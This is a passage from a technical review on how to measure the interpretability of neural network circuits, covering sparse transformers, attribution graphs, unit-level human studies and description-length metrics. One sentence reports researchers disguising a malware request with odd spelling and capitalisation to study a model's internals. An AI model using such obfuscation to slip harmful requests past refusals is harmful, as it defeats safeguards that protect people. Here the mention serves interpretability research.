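| Penalty on weight size only | 4.5% / 4.4% | 2.34 / 1.38 | 94.3 / 86.1 |
| No penalty | 13.7% / 13.7% | 8.94 / 7.12 | 95.4 / 86.5 |

Brain-inspired training gave the smallest circuits on both tasks. Its output gap was clearly smaller than ordinary training's, but for straight lines it was indistinguishable from the simple penalty's. The search was only about 2% faster than in the ordinary network.

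The circuit sizes are weaker evidence about the tasks than they seem. Nainani kept a fixed number of neurons in each layer, which is presumably why the ordinary network has 13.7% of its connections left in both cases. In a network that is already sparse, the same number of neurons has fewer connections. Nainani acknowledged that limiting a network to fewer connections might also leave it with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A small circuit made of such neurons could be harder to understand than a larger one, but the study had no human readers to test this.

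### Pruning to a fixed loss

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used edge count as their main measure of interpretability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. To produce language models with small circuits, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

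Their nodes and edges are very small units. A transformer's layers pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel counts as three nodes and two edges.

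The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

For each task, an algorithm looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. A coin toss would have a loss of 0.69. The algorithm attaches a switch to each node and adjusts the switches to reduce both the loss and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. The score is the geometric mean of the edge counts for the 20 tasks, so one very large circuit can't dominate it.

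Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers switched off a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed. So the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, at least by this kind of ablation.

Part of the 16-fold difference may arise because the algorithm prunes nodes rather than edges, so an edge disappears only when a node at one end does. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with one non-zero weight in ten has about 10. Many of the 100 may hardly matter, but the algorithm can't remove them individually. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Until someone does this for both models, we don't know how much of the dense circuit a person would have to read.

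The size of an extracted circuit also depends on the search method. Choosing nodes by a simpler estimate of importance produced much larger circuits at every loss tested. A published edge count is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and a better search could lower it without changing the network.

### A circuit with nine edges

Gao and colleagues traced three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works like this:

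1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind and writes the result to channel 985.
2. A second neuron in that layer records which kind it is in channel 460, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head decides which earlier position to copy from. It does this by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. The query here is practically constant and the key comes from channel 985, so the head picks out the opening quotation mark.
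4. The head copies the value from channel 460 to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

Someone who has read these steps can simulate the circuit and knows what each part is for. But the nine edges are only those that matter for this task. In total, 41 edges connect the two neurons and the attention channels to the rest of the model, and a reader who didn't know the task in advance would have to consider them all.

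The second circuit determines how many brackets close a list. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, which gives an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. A second head turns that estimate into a choice between one bracket and two. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, so by edge count it is easier to understand than the first. But its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers considered this the more complex task and thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. To simplify the circuit, they removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, which the pruning algorithm can't do.

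A successful prediction gave better evidence of understanding. If the model averages the bracket signal, a long list should dilute it, and the model should then close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment struggled with this "what if" kind of understanding, but here the prediction came from experts who had analyzed the circuit.

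Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing leftover nodes and testing the descriptions, which is long for a circuit with nine edges. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and their own work supports this, since most of the effort came after an algorithm had made the circuit small.

### The price of sparsity

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. More training text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

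Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They do not expect such models to match the leading systems.

The researchers hope sparse models can still help explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent the mark in related ways, but it doesn't show that the dense model has an equally small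 circuit.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses the single weight as its unit. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. An edge shared by two circuits therefore doesn't reduce the work of understanding them if it must be explained separately in each.

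### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead left the model unchanged and built a more readable substitute for part of it. In the substitute, a much larger set of extracted features replaces the neurons in each layer, and only a few features are active at a time. A feature might respond to the word "digital" or make the model more likely to say a particular word. They built substitutes for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The Haiku substitute used up to 30 million features.

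The best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy ones. To correct the substitute on a single prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

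An attribution graph shows how the active features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes contribute to one output. To measure a node's influence, researchers multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. Suppose feature X supplies 60% of the output's input and feature Y supplies 40%. X gets half of its input from the words of the prompt and half from an error node, while Y gets all of its input from the words. The error node's influence is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the influence of the words is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

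The 0.7 is called the replacement score, the share of the influence that the graph can trace all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. It is more lenient because it gives partial credit for a path that breaks off partway. One graph for the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

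### One prompt at four thresholds

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and lowers completeness by about 20%. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

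Ameisen and colleagues call the choice of thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they published the graph at four threshold settings. The completeness score counts pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The model and prompt are the same in every row, but the largest graph has almost nine times as many nodes as the smallest. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 points of completeness, while the last 99 nodes add only 4, so it makes sense for a reader with limited time to stop early. There is no point at which the graph is finished, so "55 nodes" describes a compromise between size and completeness that the researchers found convenient.

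They also measure average path length, reasoning that a shorter chain of causes is easier to understand. On a prompt about capital cities, the average was 2.3 steps when each feature could write to all later layers, and 3.7 when it could write to only one. With features that wrote to only one layer, one path passed through seven features for Copenhagen in a row, each activating the next. Features that could write to all later layers merged these into features in the first layer.

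The shorter graph is easier to follow but may describe the model less accurately. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer, and merging the steps hides this. If the original model also reinforces these features across layers, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

### Supernodes and satisfying accounts

Even 55 nodes are too many to take in at once, so the researchers group them by hand into supernodes. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers combine the three into one box. The final diagram has a box for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", boxes for outputting each word's first letter, and a few others.

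A supernode is close to a chunk in Miller's sense. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically, but no method covered the range of groupings they needed. Grouping by hand is slow, and they say it probably loses information. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour is explained by the final diagrams, which are the ones people read, because these often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

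Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They report that when the method works, someone with a trained eye can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually get the overall picture within one to two hours. These figures are the impressions of people who built the tool, and the times exclude work on the other three-quarters of the prompts.

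Some of the failures would score well on a node count. In one prompt, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model supplies "Sally". The graph is easy to read, with features for "Sally" directly promoting the answer, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model's attention patterns picked out that name. The method treats those patterns as fixed. In another case, the researchers disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes. The graph had few features to read because the substitute had failed to represent those words.

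### What one node contains

The counts so far refer to very different things.

| Circuit | What a node is | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Years, GPT-2 small | An attention head or a layer of neurons | 68 edges |
| Closing strings, sparse model | One neuron or channel | 9 edges |
| Acronym, attribution graph | One feature at one position in the text | 55 nodes |

A single attention head in GPT-2 small contains nearly 200,000 weights. An edge between two heads means that information passes between them, but a person still has to find out what the information is. In the sparse model, an edge is one multiplication. Understanding the 68 edges may therefore take far more than seven or eight times as much work as understanding the 9 edges, and the table doesn't show how much more.

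Counting smaller units can raise the total without adding anything to learn. In an attribution graph, a feature active on five words counts as five nodes. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on neighbouring words, usually with similar connections. Gao and colleagues' switches apply to all positions, so a node counts once however long the text is.

A circuit's node count can also depend on how many features the researcher chooses to extract. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the total number grew. A larger set of features can therefore split one step of the mechanism into several nodes.

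The choice of prompts can also hide part of a circuit. In the task about sets and strings, Gao and colleagues used pairs of prompts that shared a variable name but differed in what the variable held. If they had replaced each activation with its value on the other prompt, the part of the circuit that copies the name would have kept the same values and appeared irrelevant. In early experiments, this kind of replacement made good scores much easier to get, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying on inspection. Replacing activations with their averages avoids this omission. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values drawn at random from real text, and the circuits did much worse on it.

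### Holding the task and the loss fixed

Two counts from the same experiment are still comparable. Gao and colleagues used the same tasks, definition of an edge, ablation and search for both the sparse and the dense model. They also varied the target loss and found that the ratio between the two counts stayed at roughly 16, so the result doesn't depend on their choice of 0.15 as the target. Conmy and colleagues likewise plotted edges against divergence, and Ameisen and colleagues plotted nodes against completeness. Such curves show whether one method gives smaller circuits than another at every level of accuracy, which a single count can't show.

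This defence works only if the settings are the same. Gao and colleagues warn that they ran many of their experiments at different times with slightly different settings, which makes numbers from different plots in their paper hard to compare. Comparing edge counts from different laboratories is even riskier.

Two circuits with the same loss can also differ in how hard their nodes are to understand. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace each activation with one of two values, "on" or "off". If a node's activation can be replaced this way, a reader only needs to know when the node is on. Otherwise, the reader also has to understand what the activation's strength means, as with the signal for nesting depth. The results were noisy, but the replacement generally worked better in models with more non-zero weights, even though their circuits had more edges.

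## Description length and the cost of understanding each node

A node count gives the same weight to a neuron that detects quotation marks and a neuron that nobody can explain. A metric that gave more weight to harder-to-understand nodes would need evidence of how much nodes differ in difficulty, and experiments on image-recognition networks provide some.

### Matching images to a unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people can tell what a single unit responds to. A unit was usually one channel of a convolutional network, which is the output of one pattern detector applied across the whole image. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw one new image of each kind and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing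 would score 50%.

The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks, with 30 people judging each unit. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 76,000 of their roughly 130,000 answers passed the quality checks. When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% on average for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old and was the smallest, with 6.8 million parameters compared with 89 million in the largest. Synthetic images, which an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit, helped people less than photographs did.

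The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most extreme in ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers also drew the new images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still very high. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. Units that were easy with the most extreme images were not necessarily easy with the less extreme ones. Participants had apparently learned what a unit's strongest examples looked like, which is little help in understanding its role on ordinary images.

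On average, the networks hardly differed in how easy their units were to understand, but units within the same network differed considerably. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict which units would be easy from how sparse their activations were, since a unit that responds only to a very particular feature might be easier to recognise, and from how concentrated the activation was within an image. Neither property was reliably related to people's scores.

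Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, found a similar problem with selectivity, which is how well a neuron's activation separates one concept from others. Ten neurons from an image model had almost identical selectivity, but their scores on a composite measure varied by about 14% of the average. The composite also included the neurons' effect on the model's output, their robustness and people's ability to recognise the concept. Ten neurons are too few to establish a general pattern.

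### Scoring 70 million units

Running the experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that other researchers had tuned to human judgements. For each of the two new images, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is much higher for the correct image than for the other, the predicted chance of a right answer is close to 1. The unit's score is the average predicted chance over 20 such tasks.

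Across individual units, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. Random variation in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then made predictions for untested units, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks. Predictions averaged 0.99 for the easy units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hard ones. Results from 236 new participants came close to these figures.

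If people either recognise the right image or guess with even odds, a score of 0.99 means they recognise it 98% of the time, and a score of 0.6 means they recognise it 20% of the time. A circuit of ten easy units would have the same node count as a circuit of ten hard ones.

The program then scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the difference came from the hardest units. In networks with the widest spread, a separate group of units scored barely above chance.

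The success of an image-similarity program also suggests that the task may mostly measure whether a unit's strongest examples look alike. A unit that responded to anything with wheels might score badly because trains and skateboards look different, even though "has wheels" is easy to understand. The task also doesn't measure what the unit contributes to later layers, which a person reading a circuit has to know.

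For language models, other language models now do most of this scoring. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one model usually writes a description of a feature from examples, and prediction tasks then test the description. One widely used system made this about 150 times cheaper than the original version. Researchers can therefore score many features, but a language model reads the descriptions in these tests, not a person.

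### Adding up the bits

Information theory offers a way to put the number of nodes and the difficulty of each node on one scale. Suppose we have to send someone a complete description of a circuit. The message must list the connections, explain every node, and correct any mistakes the explanation makes about the network's behaviour. Its length in bits is the description length:

description length = bits for the wiring + bits for the nodes' meanings + bits for the remaining error

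The minimum description length principle is to prefer the explanation with the shortest total description. Naming one of N nodes takes log₂ N bits, so specifying an edge takes 2 log₂ N bits, because it means naming both the node it leaves and the node it enters. The example below assumes two edges per node and the same remaining error in every circuit.

| | 10 nodes | 40 nodes | 160 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
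| Edges | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| Bits for the wiring | 133 | 852 | 4,686 |
| Bits to explain one node | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Bits to explain all nodes | 2,000 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Total | 2,133 | 1,652 | 6,286 |

Twenty bits are enough to pick one concept from a list of about a million. A node that responds to several unrelated things needs a longer description. The 40-node circuit has four times as many edges as the 10-node one, but its total description is 23% shorter because its nodes are much easier to explain. Splitting the nodes further doesn't help, since the wiring of the 160-node circuit alone takes more bits to describe than either of the other circuits in full.

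The ranking depends on the assumption that each of the 40 nodes takes 20 bits to explain. The 10-node circuit would have the shorter description if each node in the 40-node circuit took more than 32 bits to explain, or if correcting that circuit's mistakes took about 482 more bits than correcting the 10-node circuit's. We can calculate the bits needed to describe the wiring from the graph, but not the bits needed to explain what a node means, and the figures we have used for those so far are made up.

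### Choosing the size of a feature dictionary

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies description length to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct the activations and by how many features are active at once, on the assumption that fewer active features are easier to interpret. Taken to the extreme, these criteria favour a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible input, which would explain nothing even though only one feature would be active at a time.

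Description length penalises such a dictionary because naming an entry takes more bits when there are more entries to choose from. The upper limit for one token (a word or piece of a word) is roughly

bits per token = active features × (bits for a feature's strength + log₂ of dictionary size)

They compared three ways to describe activations in GPT-2 small, allowing 7 bits for each strength.

| Description | Active numbers | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
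|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which is the result of multiplying by 7 where the formula adds 7. The sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description after the correction, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors it because its description loses some information, while the other two are exact.

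These totals leave out the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a sender has to transmit it only once, so its length becomes negligible when there are enough activations to send. Leaving it out makes sense for a computer, but a person has to learn what the entries mean. At one minute each, 25,000 features would take more than 400 hours. A person could skip most of them when studying a single prompt, but not when trying to understand the whole layer.

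The researchers choose a dictionary size by fixing an acceptable error, training autoencoders of different sizes that meet it, and selecting the one with the shortest description. On MNIST digits, small dictionaries needed many active features, which looked like small fragments or points. Very large dictionaries had features that resembled whole digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, but the researchers judged this by looking at the features themselves and did not test the features on other readers.

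Description length also gives a rule for when to split a feature. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each feature, or separate entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". The table gives the average number of active features for each dictionary and the average number of bits needed to report which ones are present.

| | Active features, two entries | Active features, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
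|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Both on 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Counting active features always favours the split, but description length favours it only in the second row, where A and B nearly always occur together and a reader might well think of the pair as one thing.

Adding up the effort needed to understand each feature assumes that a person can understand the features one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this property independent additivity and argue that interpretability requires it. Without it, a person might have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs. The property concerns how features combine to reproduce one layer's activations. Later layers can still combine the features in complicated ways, which a description of that one layer doesn't cover.

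### Trading components for wiring

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that covers whole models. It represents a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and treats the diagram separately from what each box computes. In a compositional interpretation, the explanation attached to a box has to agree with an explanation of what that box computes. A reader can then understand each box individually and combine the explanations by following the wires.

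The description length has three parts:

- The wiring is the cost of writing down the diagram.
- The components are the cost of writing down what each box computes.
- The interpretation is the cost of relating those computations to concepts the reader has.

Wiring and components together make up the representation complexity, which a computer can calculate. The effort of interpretation varies from reader to reader. The remaining error isn't part of the sum, because the user sets a limit on it and looks for the shortest explanation within that limit.

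A compressive refinement redraws the diagram to lower its representation complexity while keeping its output the same or nearly the same. Gauderis and colleagues work through a small linear model that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
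| Three boxes, with a shared step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three boxes, animal and colour separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| Two boxes, animal and colour separate | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

In the second version, 32 of the inputs pass through a box that reduces them to four values, which go to both the animal box and the colour box. The colour box makes no real use of them. The third version removes the wire that carries them to the colour box, along with its eight weights. This saves 80 bits and lets a person study colour without thinking about animals.

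The example ends there, but the fourth version is much shorter. Because the model is linear, the two steps that identify the animal can be multiplied into one table of 64 weights. A person might still prefer the longer version if the four values between those steps stood for recognisable features such as wings and fur, because it would show how the model identifies the animal.

### Proofs, a conjecture and one example

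Gauderis and colleagues prove that their total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation. They argue that describing a whole never takes more bits than describing its parts and their arrangement, and that describing a result never takes more bits than describing the input and the procedure that produced it. Because the total is only an upper bound, a refinement could reduce it without making the shortest description any shorter.

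They also show that a refinement reduces the total if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation, which follows from the definition of the total. They further show that compression always helps if the coding scheme is "comonotonic", meaning that it never gives a shorter code to a model that is harder to interpret. This result is correct, but it assumes the link between short codes and understanding that we want to establish.

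The reason to expect such a link is a conjecture, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, the conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain things implicitly, as long as the explanations are not too complex. The regularities that a network uses to solve a task are often ones that people use too, as with the pen strokes. If so, removing everything else should leave something a person can recognise. Gauderis and colleagues state that none of their formal results depend on the conjecture.

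Some evidence points the other way. Among the 835 image networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have lower machine interpretability scores (correlation about −0.5). In one network that Zimmermann and colleagues followed through training, the average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose. They suggest that more complex detectors replace simple ones for things like colour. These results show that good performance alone doesn't make the parts of a network easy to recognise, but they don't refute the conjecture, because a better decomposition might reveal understandable parts that can't be seen in individual units.

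To keep the wiring diagram manageable, the theory relies on a separate result that deep networks of polynomial size can approximate functions built from many small parts, each depending on only a few variables. This limits how fast the diagram grows, but a diagram of polynomial size could still have 1,000², or one million, parts.

In the paper, Gauderis and colleagues tested the method only on the animal-and-colour model, working by hand with a coding scheme they describe as naive and not comonotonic. They did not apply the method to a trained network or test it with people.

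### When a short code is readable

Description length measures readability only if the code gives short names to the things people find easy. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the original text but unreadable. Lalor and Guo's score has the same limitation, because it depends on which procedures the reader already knows. In the earlier example, a reader familiar with the concepts might need 20 bits for each of the 40 nodes. For a reader who needed 35 bits per node, the total would rise to 2,252 bits and the 10-node circuit would become the simpler one.

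Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving shorter codes to models with properties we expect to make them interpretable, such as sparsity, low dimensionality or hierarchy. Sparsity has had mixed results in image networks. Researchers found that sparsely activated units were no easier for people to understand. They also compared one layer's original units with features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference in machine interpretability scores, though they called this comparison exploratory. Features in language models may behave differently.

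It also matters which description should be short. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides a network's weights into components and minimises the description length of the components used on each input. This corresponds to the work per prediction that Lipton describes. A network could score well on it even if its full set of components was very large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to a language model with 67 million parameters and includes a section on what kind of description should be short.

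Research on compact proofs provides some evidence that understanding and compression go together. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove minimum accuracy. The more the researchers understood about a model, the less computation the proof needed. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models had only one layer and performed a toy task. People who understand a model may be able to write a shorter proof, but a metric would have to infer understanding from the short proof, and one produced by a computer may not help anyone understand the model.

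Machine scores alone can't establish how well people understand a network. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that networks optimised for their score may do well on it and still be obscure to people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared machine-based and human-based metrics in psychophysical experiments and concluded that the machine-based ones did not represent what matters to people.

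*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a suitable measure, which it calls explanation utility:

explanation utility = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 55% of the time without an explanation and 80% of the time with one, the explanation's utility is 0.25. An experimenter could give one group a 10-node account and another an equally faithful 40-node account whose simpler nodes make its total description shorter, so that node count and description length rank the two accounts differently. Recording how long people took to learn each account would also help replace the invented figures of 200 and 20 bits with measured ones.
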